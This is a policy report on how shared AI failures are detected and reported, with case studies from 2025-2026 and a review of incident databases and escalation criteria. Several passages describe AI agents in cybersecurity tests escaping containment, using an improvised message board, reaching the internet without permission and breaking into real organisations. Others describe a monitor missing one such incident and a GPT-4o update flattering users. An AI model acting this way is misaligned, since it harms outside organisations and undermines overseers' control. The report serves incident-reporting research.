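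People recognised the failure quickly because it was obvious. Computers stopped working within minutes of one another, crash screens often named a CrowdStrike file, and computers without Falcon kept running. CrowdStrike also knew exactly what it had just released. Users have none of these clues when a language model occasionally omits an exception, and its provider may release several changes before anyone complains.

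Even so, many early accounts confused the failure with a separate fault that had disrupted Microsoft's cloud services in the central United States hours earlier and grounded some flights there. An analyst who grouped reports by date and symptom might have made the same mistake, since both failures would have produced reports from airlines whose Windows-based systems had failed.

Outside authorities could see that Falcon was involved, but they needed CrowdStrike to explain why it had failed. The company later reported in a review that the software expected 20 input values while the new configuration referred to a 21st, so the program tried to read memory it should not have accessed.

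National agencies, including those in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, helped mainly with the response, passing on repair instructions and warning about criminals offering fake fixes. Recognising the problem had taken about an hour, but recovery took most of a week, and technicians had to repair many computers by hand. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that 97% of its Windows sensors were back online.

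### The CVE funding scare of April 2025

Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a public catalogue that gives each known software flaw its own number. If a Finnish researcher and a Portuguese bank cite the same number, they know they are discussing the same flaw. AI incident reports have no widely used equivalent, which is one reason they are hard to match.

The non-profit MITRE has run the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue since 1999, with US government funding. More than 400 organisations, many of them software companies, can assign CVE numbers, each within its own area. Organisations around the world therefore share the work of assigning numbers, but everyone relies on the same central catalogue.

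In a letter leaked on 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its funding to run the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities would run out the next day. It said a break in service could affect national vulnerability databases, security tools and incident response. The US cybersecurity agency CISA extended the contract for 11 months at the last moment, and the catalogue kept running. The episode showed how much the world depended on one government contract, but not how much damage a shutdown would have done.

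In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced its work on the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity scores and standardised product names to CVE entries. By May, according to the security company VulnCheck, NIST had not analysed about 93% of the flaws added since the slowdown began. The flaws still had CVE numbers, but security tools that relied on NIST's product names could no longer easily identify which organisations were at risk. A central AI register would lose its usefulness in much the same way if it stopped linking products to their foundation models, even if reports kept arriving.

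The funding scare gave new momentum to several alternatives. Some members of CVE's board announced a foundation that would end the programme's dependence on a single government funder. In May 2025, ENISA opened a European Vulnerability Database, which NIS2 had already required. Luxembourg's response centre CIRCL launched a system in which independent organisations can issue vulnerability numbers without approval from a central body.

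Having several catalogues protects against the loss of one, but it can recreate the original problem, because someone has to match the entries when each catalogue gives the same flaw a different number. The European database therefore lists the CVE number beside its own, and the Luxembourg system has a place for existing CVE numbers.

Keeping copies of a central AI incident database costs less than building separate systems to protect against its failure. If each country had a copy, it could still search old reports after the central database failed, but countries would need an agreed way to exchange new ones. Funding from more than one government would make a sudden shutdown less likely.

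## How shared AI failures were noticed in 2025 and 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that AI models in cybersecurity tests had entered the systems of outside organisations. Investigations of these cases have been voluntary and narrower than an air-accident inquiry, but the companies have published enough dates to trace much of who noticed what and when. Several faults from 2025 and 2026 that each reached many users through a single model can be traced in a similar way.

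### From Hugging Face to OpenAI

On 16 July 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the discovery to the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that matter. The company reported the break-in to law enforcement. Its staff had a log of more than 17,000 events but could not tell which AI model was responsible.

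OpenAI identified the model behind the break-in at Hugging Face. A security alert on 19 July led its staff to unusual activity by models that the company was testing, and the next day they connected this activity to the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the company's role on 21 July. Hugging Face's announcement probably made the connection easier, since OpenAI's staff could compare what they found with a public account. An authority with only Hugging Face's report could not have identified the model, because OpenAI held the records needed to do so.

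The first signs of the Hugging Face incident appeared about two months before it. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) starts on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared software store. In late May an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July heavy agent activity caused an outage in the store, but the staff who led the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. They closed the weaknesses they had found, and testing resumed. Agents reached Hugging Face's systems on 11 July.

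The relay problem of federated reporting therefore also occurs inside a single company. One team had a warning in May, but the people deciding what to do in July did not have it.

### One disclosure leads to others

Anthropic said OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to begin searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic notified its testing partner Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and told the public on 30 July.

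Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the activity, so a law requiring hacked companies to report to one global database would have produced no reports from them. In one incident, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, which automatically removed it after about an hour. Only Anthropic's search established that the package came from an AI test.

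That search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's staff found it in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, in test runs that they had wrongly left out of the search. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, of which software flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

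The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, made a separate discovery on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It published its findings on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

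Mythos 5 was also the model in one of Anthropic's incidents, so two organisations in different countries had discovered harmful behaviour from the same model within four days of each other. Their tests differed, since AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and Anthropic believed it had not. But both organisations named the model, so anyone could connect the two cases once both had published.

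Meta's case became public through the press. In *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, Mann cited unnamed people who said a Meta model had entered another company's systems and changed them. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026).

Google confirmed its incident in September, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) explains that Gemini models had entered three companies' systems in May. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the newspaper asked for comment. If so, Google knew by about late July, when Anthropic and Irregular were investigating.

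### The supplier they had in common

Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used Irregular's tests. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to mistakes in controlling internet access. In one test scenario it describes, a made-up company name matched a real website, and models from several of Irregular's customers attacked the real site instead of the simulated one.

According to Irregular, every disclosure after 30 July concerned the issue that a customer had revealed that day. Irregular's post is undated, so it is unclear whether this includes Google's case. For the customers it does cover, this was a correlated failure, though they shared a testing environment rather than a foundation model.

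Irregular dealt with all the affected customers, which gave it the same advantage as the foundation model's provider in the running example. Even so, it says it disabled the scenario and reviewed its logs after working with one customer on the problem. It found during its investigation that the incident also involved other customers. Meta and Google may well have learned of their cases through that review, though OpenAI's disclosure may also have prompted them to search.

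The firm delayed its public account until the relevant customers had commented. This respected their disclosure plans, but outsiders had to piece together the pattern from separate announcements. If a foundation model's provider treated its customers the same way, the Portuguese hospital might not learn that it had the same problem as the Irish bank until the bank went public.

### What authorities knew

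No authority is publicly known to have connected these cases before the companies did. The OECD's public incident monitor resembles a central database, compiling cases from news reports across many countries. It recorded the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, the day before OpenAI revealed its role, in OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). That entry could not identify the developer because Hugging Face did not know who it was. The monitor later linked Meta's case to those at OpenAI and Anthropic in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), but all three companies had already disclosed their cases.

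Other officials also relied on public information. On 31 July, ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, relayed OpenAI's latest findings in *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). In Washington, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) cited a Reuters article in an August letter about Meta's case. The letter called for federal rules on disclosing incidents in advanced AI tests.

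GovAI concludes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and announcements by AI companies, their victims and government testers. Authorities might have linked incidents confidentially, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected. The AI Office had a direct reporting channel by then, but it had not given the Commission a complete count.

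OpenAI's announcement reached every other developer at once, and Anthropic started its search two days later. A confidential report to a central office would have had the same effect only if the office had passed the warning on. GovAI notes that EU rules do not require developers to share lessons from an incident across the industry. The episode therefore supports warning other developers quickly more than it supports reporting to any particular office.

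### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

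Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI must therefore have discovered the breach in about August, when it was also reviewing its models' earlier behaviour after the Hugging Face incident. Roughly two months of the delay came before the discovery and one month after.

OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared early findings before finishing its internal investigation. A rule like the one in Article 73, which sets a deadline but accepts an incomplete first report, could have shortened that last month but would not have helped with the first two.

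A foreign company may also not know which office in each country handles AI incidents, and a message to the wrong one may sit unread. A single international contact point would solve this, but so would a published list of national contacts.

### Whether anyone had to report

California officials decided that the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, as GovAI recounts. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had explained in July why this was likely. Only the law's provision on models that deceive their developers could apply, and the incident had to meet all of its conditions:

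- **The model deceived its developer to get round its controls.** The agents had bypassed restrictions, but it was not yet clear whether they had tried to hide this or had simply used every available means.
- **The evaluation was not designed to elicit that behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and not whether its models would attack a real company.
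- **The event demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.** This was the hardest to satisfy, because nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited.

Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to decide whether these conditions apply, even though reporting is meant to obtain that information. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so more state offices would not have made a report mandatory.

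OpenAI notified the EU. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta question whether even this incident was reportable, because it caused no deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure or other clearly listed harm. Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but it is not binding.

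Similar cases could also fall under an exemption for research, testing and development of AI that is not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes from a test its developer meant to contain. The uncertainty is greatest when every model involved is unreleased, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. The Hugging Face incident involved both a released model and an unreleased one.

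The same event can be an incident in one register and not in another. The OECD's monitor classed the Hugging Face break-in as harm to property, while California did not require a report. If authorities had pooled only mandatory reports, California would have had none about the break-in to contribute.

Accounts differ on how the Commission followed up on OpenAI's disclosure. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation, while Uuk describes only requests for information. The Commission could in principle share any findings outside the EU. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries under confidentiality agreements. They add that some US state laws restrict what a state may share about companies' internal use of their models.

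### Faults that reached many users through one model

The testing incidents are easier to recognise as failures than the running example, because an attack on an outside company is plainly wrong once somebody sees it, whereas a worse answer may look like an ordinary mistake. Four other episodes better show how people notice faults in models already in use.

#### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users excessively and endorsed poor ideas. Many people posted examples online over the following weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

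In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its usual tests of a model update had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Users noticed the flattery within days, without any official report. They knew which product they were using, the change was easy to recognise, and they could compare examples in public. A patient whose hospital uses an unnamed model to summarise records has none of these advantages. The EU rule requiring providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents had not yet taken effect, and flattery alone would probably not have met the definition.

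#### Anthropic's service faults

The three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025 were much harder to recognise. InfoQ reports that one sent some requests to the wrong kind of server and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour, on 31 August. Another corrupted some answers from two Opus models between 25 and 28 August, and from Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third affected a smaller model, Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks.

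At least one of these bugs affected the servers behind the interface that other companies use to build products on Claude. The episode is one of the closest known matches to the running example, because deployers in several countries could have received worse answers from the same model without a visible outage. No deployer is known to have reported it to an authority, so we can't use it to compare national and central reporting routes directly.

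Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so its overall results could look normal. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback. Anthropic published its explanation on 17 September, more than two weeks after the worst hour.

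#### Outages in 2026

Outages are much easier to detect. On 23 June 2026, users around the world received errors when trying to reach Claude's developer interface. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services, detected the problem from about 14:20 UTC, according to its *Anthropic Outage Analysis* (2026). Its first public update is timed at 18:00 UTC. The company didn't need reports from deployers because failed connections are visible from outside.

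Unrelated failures can look as if they share a cause, though. On 3 September 2026, four AI vendors had overlapping outages. Info-Tech Research Group cautions that the overlap did not prove the vendors shared a single point of failure. A central office that received reports from customers of all four might have raised a false alarm unless it also learned what each vendor had found.

### The cases compared

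The table lists the cases in the order they began. "At the latest" means that an authority could have read the public announcement, even if nobody had notified it directly.

| Case | Began | Who noticed first | When an authority learned | When the shared cause or wider pattern became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | Users, who compared examples online | No known report | By 28 April |
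| Claude service faults | August 2025 | Users, who complained about worse answers | No known report | 17 September |
| Anthropic's four test incidents | January 2026 | Anthropic, in searches of old records in July and August | 30 July at the latest | 30 July for three; September for the fourth |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | First signs 12 May; break-in 11 July 2026 | An OpenAI team saw early signs in May; Hugging Face detected the break-in | About 16 July, when Hugging Face said it had told law enforcement | 21 July |
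| Google's test incident | May 2026 | Unclear; Google probably knew by late July | September at the latest | September |
| Medicare breach | June 2026 | OpenAI, in about August | September | September |
| Claude outage | 23 June 2026 | Users and an outside monitor | No known report | The same day |
| AISI's test incident | 25 July 2026 | AISI's security team, on 28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta's test incident | Unclear | Unclear; unnamed sources told the press | 5 August at the latest | 5 August |

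No authority is known to have recognised the problem in any of the nine cases from reports sent to it. AISI is the only government body that found a case itself, and it did so because it was running the test. This is weak support for existing reporting systems, but it doesn't show that another route would have worked better, because in most of the cases there were few or no official reports to send.

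Nine cases are far too few to estimate how often each channel works, and several are related. The sample is also biased, as with accident inquiries, because we know about these cases only through disclosure. It would leave out faults that a regulator quietly traced from confidential reports, that companies kept to themselves, or that nobody noticed. Even Anthropic, which was looking for incidents, initially found only three of the four it now knows about.

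Most of the 2026 incidents also happened during testing, often with safeguards switched off. Developers keep detailed records of tests but usually have much less access to what happens inside a hospital's product, so these cases may make providers seem better at tracing faults in everyday use than they are.

### What providers' own monitoring saw and missed

OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but the software was not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI later ran its current monitoring system on the records and concluded that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

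People at OpenAI had already seen warning signs in May, so better software would not have solved everything. The company has since written clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on its first three incidents and reports that its new live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. Filters in one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents, while those in its automated coding product would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real harm.

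These events are also hard to find because they are rare. The three incidents in Anthropic's first search involved six of the 141,006 runs. Someone reading 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular adds that ordinary monitoring tools struggle with security tests because models are supposed to attack targets in these tests, so nearly every log looks suspicious. The important distinction is whether the target was real, and models often reached real targets only after hundreds of steps.

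A summarising model that drops exceptions poses the opposite problem, because almost nothing in its logs looks suspicious. A monitor designed to detect break-ins or deception would be unlikely to flag a short, fluent summary. Someone would have to compare the summary with the original document, which the provider may not be allowed to read. The faults of 2025 suggest that providers still need user complaints to detect this kind of problem, and that those complaints must be detailed enough for the provider to find the cause.

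Providers see even less of open models that customers run on their own computers, so Matias and Zhang want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, not just the models' developers.

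## Tests of AI reporting criteria and incident databases

Collecting more reports helps only if officials can tell which ones matter to other countries and which belong together. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for making that judgement and tried them on ten AI incidents. They know of no earlier work that tested such criteria against real cases.

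### Eight criteria and ten incidents

An official applies the criteria in order, as a flowchart:

1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident within the scope of the rules, or does an exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Is it so dangerous that it always warrants escalation? This covers help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's weights and a developer's loss of control.
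4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents?
5. Has it caused a recognised kind of harm, at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The result is to escalate the incident for international coordination, alert other countries to it, or discard it.

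| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored hackers' use of Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; AI targeting by the Israeli military; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

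The hacking case met the third criterion, so it went straight to escalation. The ricin plot apparently failed the first criterion, because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part.

In the running example, the order of the steps could lead an official to discard the Portuguese hospital's report too early. The hospital blames its own records, so the report might fail the first step and never reach the fourth, where comparing it with the Irish and Finnish reports could have pointed to the AI model as the cause. The first step allows for degrees of confidence about AI's role, so officials could reduce this risk by letting doubtful cases through.

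### How clustering changed two results

Under the fourth criterion, officials look for three kinds of shared root cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. They then assess the matching incidents as one. The idea comes partly from DORA's rule on repeated IT incidents at a bank.

This step changed the results for the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm. At the peak, Grok users created about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might rate level 2 or 3, but that millions together would reach level 4 or 5. In the psychological harm case, no single conversation would have reached the threshold, but OpenAI had estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

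However, the scoring is hard to follow. Gomez and colleagues also report that neither case reached level 4 in any one category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, but the criteria have no rule for combining categories. Gomez and colleagues therefore seem to have based the two escalations on their own judgement that the total harm was severe, rather than on the criteria as written.

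Both clusters were also easy to form, because the images came from one product and OpenAI had published the estimate of affected users itself. Neither required finding a link between reports from a hospital, a bank and a benefits agency. To apply the criterion to those three reports, an official would already need to know or suspect their root cause, which the comparison is supposed to reveal. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that matching incidents across providers may be difficult in practice.

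A network of more than 280 websites published Russian propaganda for AI developers to collect as training data, and an audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated its stories 33% of the time. The chatbots came from different companies, so an analyst who grouped reports only by foundation model would have separated reports of the same disinformation.

The study is useful for finding gaps in rules, but it is weak evidence about how well its criteria would work. The same researchers wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and decided which results were correct. They accept that other assessors might have judged differently and that ten incidents cannot represent every risk. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both include the same entry from the AI Incident Database. The sample contains no incidents that look related but aren't, so it can't be used to estimate how often clustering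 would raise a false alarm. The results also don't include the date on which an authority could have recognised each pattern.

### Harms that accumulate

Gomez and colleagues use the two clustered cases to argue that current law misses harms that build up across incidents. Half a million people could be harmed without triggering a report if the harm to each person were too small. California's threshold for catastrophic harm applies to "a single incident", with no provision for adding incidents together. The EU AI Act refers to risks that can spread "at scale across the value chain", but its definition of a serious incident has no criterion for a pattern of incidents.

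This is a fair reading of both laws, though the EU's Code of Practice partly fills the gap by asking providers of the most powerful models to report patterns from their own monitoring. The argument rests on the wording of the laws. The EU's national reporting route has barely begun, so it has had little chance to miss a real case.

Some harms have no clear beginning or end. If chatbots harm a small share of users every week in every country, the criteria for cross-border spread are always met, and officials must either escalate permanently or ignore the problem. Gomez and colleagues instead propose an alarm for abnormal changes, like those banks use for fraud losses. Suppose a model normally drops an important exception from 2 summaries in 1,000. A rise to 6 in 1,000 after an update would trigger an investigation, but the usual rate would not.

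Such an alarm requires a reliable baseline, but developers hold most of the data and measure different things. OpenAI counts users with signs of particular mental health problems, while Anthropic looks for conversations with "disempowerment potential". A central office could not add those figures together.

### What the records contain

Public databases are the closest thing to a pooled set of AI incident reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared two of them as of May 2024: the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. The two databases shared only six fields: the incident's number, title, description and date, and the system's developer and deployer. AIAAIC also had fields for the country and the system's name.

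The AI Incident Database now also records systems. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to enter the product or model under "implicated systems" when a source names it, along with a general class such as chatbots.

| Record | Foundation model | Version | Deployer | Country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | If a source names it | No separate field | Yes | No separate field |
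| AIAAIC | System name, which may be only the product | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
| OECD's incident monitor | If news reports name it | If news reports give it | If news reports name it | If news reports give it |
| Template by Sidhu and colleagues | Required | Required | If the deployer files the report | No separate question |

The last row is a form proposed by Sidhu and colleagues, who also compared official templates. Their form lets reporters mark dates and numbers of victims as unknown, but not the model, which could be a problem for a hospital that doesn't know which model its tool uses.

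According to their comparison, the European Commission's template identifies a product by its number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These details would identify the hospital's summarising tool precisely, but not the model inside it. If the vendor switched models without changing its own version number, two reports about the same product could concern different models. The country is easier to identify, because the report goes to the authority where the incident occurred. When a model's provider reports to the AI Office, the office at least knows which company developed the model.

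The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria and puts more emphasis on context, such as how people were using the system, how autonomous it was and whether it interacted with other systems. Reporters can also indicate whether the failure lay in the data, the model or the wider system. An analyst would still need the model's name and version to match two such reports.

Even the shared fields can mean different things. *Whose Risks Count* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited a Meta AI system as the system's deployers. The database's definition of a deployer covers anyone who intentionally uses a system, but an analyst who applied the AI Act's definition might list only Meta.

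### How often anyone knows the model

There appears to be no published figure for how often incident records identify the underlying model. The closest is from MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies incidents in the AI Incident Database and lists the developer as unknown in almost half of them. Anyone who knew the model would normally know its developer, so probably not much more than half of those records could identify the model.

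The true share is likely to be much lower, because a record may name a vendor as the developer and omit the company that built the model. In the stress test's small sample of ten summaries, three name a product that runs on a foundation model (Claude Code, Grok and ChatGPT), and none gives the model's version, although these are unusually well-known cases.

Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar gap after merging the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor into a dataset of 9,001 incidents. Of the 3,828 incidents that involved malicious use, 1,706 (45%) had no record of which organisation had provided or deployed the system.

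The earlier waiting-time calculation assumed that half of usable reports named the model. These figures suggest that assumption was optimistic, at least for public records. Atherton and McGregor warn editors not to fill the gaps by inferring a developer from a system's style or market share, and do not require them to research missing systems every time they edit an older record.

### Looking for patterns

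In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether public records at least reveal broad trends. They applied methods that health agencies use to track epidemics with incomplete data, and sorted AI harms into six phases, from no known cases through rapid growth to rare and under control.

California's collision reports for self-driving cars provided a check on the AI Incident Database. The state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision within ten days, whether or not the press covers it. From 2019 to early 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month.

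The two series barely moved together, with a correlation of 0.12. Shifting one by up to six months to allow for slow reporting raised this only to 0.20, which was not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues then assigned each month to a phase, using each source separately. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This agreement scores 0.06 on the scale used earlier for shared errors, barely better than chance.

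The state's data also contained five abrupt changes, only two of which appeared in the AI Incident Database. One of the three missing changes, in mid-2023, probably reflected the suspension of the robotaxi company Cruise.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts can still interpret the database by adding their own knowledge. The researchers read the individual reports and identified when Waymo and Cruise expanded or withdrew. But they already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel without that knowledge repeated the exercise.

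No official count of deepfake incidents exists for comparison. The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake tools, Abraham and colleagues dated the change to March 2022. Their data ran to September 2025, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have detected the change in 2022.

Both cases follow a kind of harm over time, so neither tests whether pooled records reveal a fault shared through one model. The car comparison is still discouraging, because a database that misses most changes in visible crashes in one US state is unlikely to show a slight rise in dropped exceptions across three countries.

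#### Slow and uneven coverage

Public records can also arrive late. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the date a database listed for an incident was a median of 117 days after the harm began, among incidents where both dates were known. That is more than twice the 50-day limit in the earlier 12-country example. The comparison is rough because the 117 days include time before anyone noticed the harm, but it suggests that these databases are better for research than for early warning.

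The contents of incident databases depend heavily on a few countries and people. Agarwal and Nene found that 47% of AIAAIC's incidents were listed under the United States, compared with 6% for China and 2% for India. Four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, and its most common sources were English-language outlets such as *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. If a Finnish newspaper covered the refused benefit claim and no Portuguese outlet covered the hospital's mistake, an analyst would see a problem only in Finland, if at all.

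News coverage can also draw on the databases. Abraham and colleagues recount that the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, *The Guardian* attributed a similar claim to a "study". Such publicity could cause the false alarms described earlier.

McGregor, who founded the database, wanted companies and governments to supply their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) writes that after eight years this has not happened as he hoped, partly because companies fear that a written account of harm will become evidence in a lawsuit. He advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where information sharing is already familiar, but this would again leave out faults like the dropped exceptions.

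### One incident or a thousand

Suppose a faulty update causes 1,000 bad summaries in 40 products across 12 countries. A register could count this as one fault, 12 national incidents, 40 product failures or 1,000 harmful events.

All four numbers are useful, but the number of separate products is probably the most useful for detecting a shared fault. Five complaints about tools from five vendors that use the same model point towards the model more strongly than a thousand complaints about one vendor's tool, which may reflect a mistake by that vendor. The number of events indicates the amount of harm, and the number of countries shows who needs a warning.

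The choice of how to count incidents can determine whether an alarm sounds. If the threshold is five incidents, a register that files everything as one incident will never reach it, while one that counts every event could reach it after five customers of one bank complain about the same wrong answer.

Existing databases don't count consistently. In the stress test, the AI Incident Database has one entry for thousands of Grok images but four for the Russian influence campaign. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to create an entry for a whole campaign and further entries for events within it that have their own date, victim or location, but advise against a separate entry for every image or post. A study that found a pattern without identifying individual cases would count as an "issue" rather than an incident, so proof that a model dropped 3% of exceptions might not appear among the incidents.

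*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor contain entries that combine several events or describe a general pattern. It still treats their totals as a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many cases go unreported.

Drug-safety databases keep a report for each patient, and analysts record a suspected common cause separately as a signal. An AI register could likewise give each event its own number and link it to a suspected fault, then remove the link if the suspicion proved wrong.

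### Two accurate records that do not match

Here is how the Portuguese and Finnish cases might look in a shared database, with invented product names:

| Field | Portuguese record | Finnish record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Patient given unsafe drug | Carer's benefit claim refused |
| Date | 4 March | 19 March |
| System | MedBrief 3.1 | ClaimAssist 8 |
| Developer | A medical software vendor | A government IT contractor |
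| Deployer | A hospital | A benefits agency |
| Harm | Physical injury | Breach of rights |
| Suspected cause | Incomplete patient summary | Exemption not applied |

All the records are correct, but no two match. A search for medical errors would find only the first, and a search for wrongly refused benefits would find only the second. Better translation would not help, because the records describe different products and harms.

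The AI Incident Database's method of grouping similar cases would not help much either. Editors may call one incident a "variant" of another only if both involve the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If the system is unknown in either case, Atherton and McGregor recommend a looser "related incident" link. Even if editors knew that both products used the same model, an injury and a refused benefit would probably not count as similar harms.

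Adding the model and version to both records would let an analyst make a first match, provided that everyone used the same names. But hundreds of unrelated reports might list a popular model every month, so the records would also need a common description of what went wrong, such as "left out a condition stated in the source document". An analyst could then search for reports of that error since the model's last update, across every product that uses the model, and find both cases.

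## Which reporting architecture would catch a shared model failure

Even if every record named the model, its version and the type of error, a reporting system would still need people to file reports, someone to search them for matches, and a rule for what to do when a match is found. Published proposals cover some of these needs, but few deal with patterns that cross borders.

### What the proposals would change

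Several proposals start within one country. Alongside the common reporting rules described earlier, CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Dixon and Frase (2025) drafted the reporting fields in *AI Incidents* and would make near misses reportable by law. Their form relies on a system card, a model card and a datasheet for technical details. These documents describe an AI system, its model and its data. A model card may state the version, but the form has no separate field for it, so an analyst could not easily sort reports by version.

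Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and railways. They found that few systems try both to teach lessons and to hold companies accountable. They also cite a study that gives a reason to accept reports from many kinds of people. It estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft were reported to the US aviation authority, mostly through one system but with contributions from at least ten others. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.

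GovAI's September 2026 brief focuses on developers of the most advanced models. It recommends that they report near misses and failures during internal use, preserve specified data, and share lessons across the industry. It also recommends more reliable ways to identify which AI agent caused an incident. None of its seven recommendations is about pooling reports from different countries.

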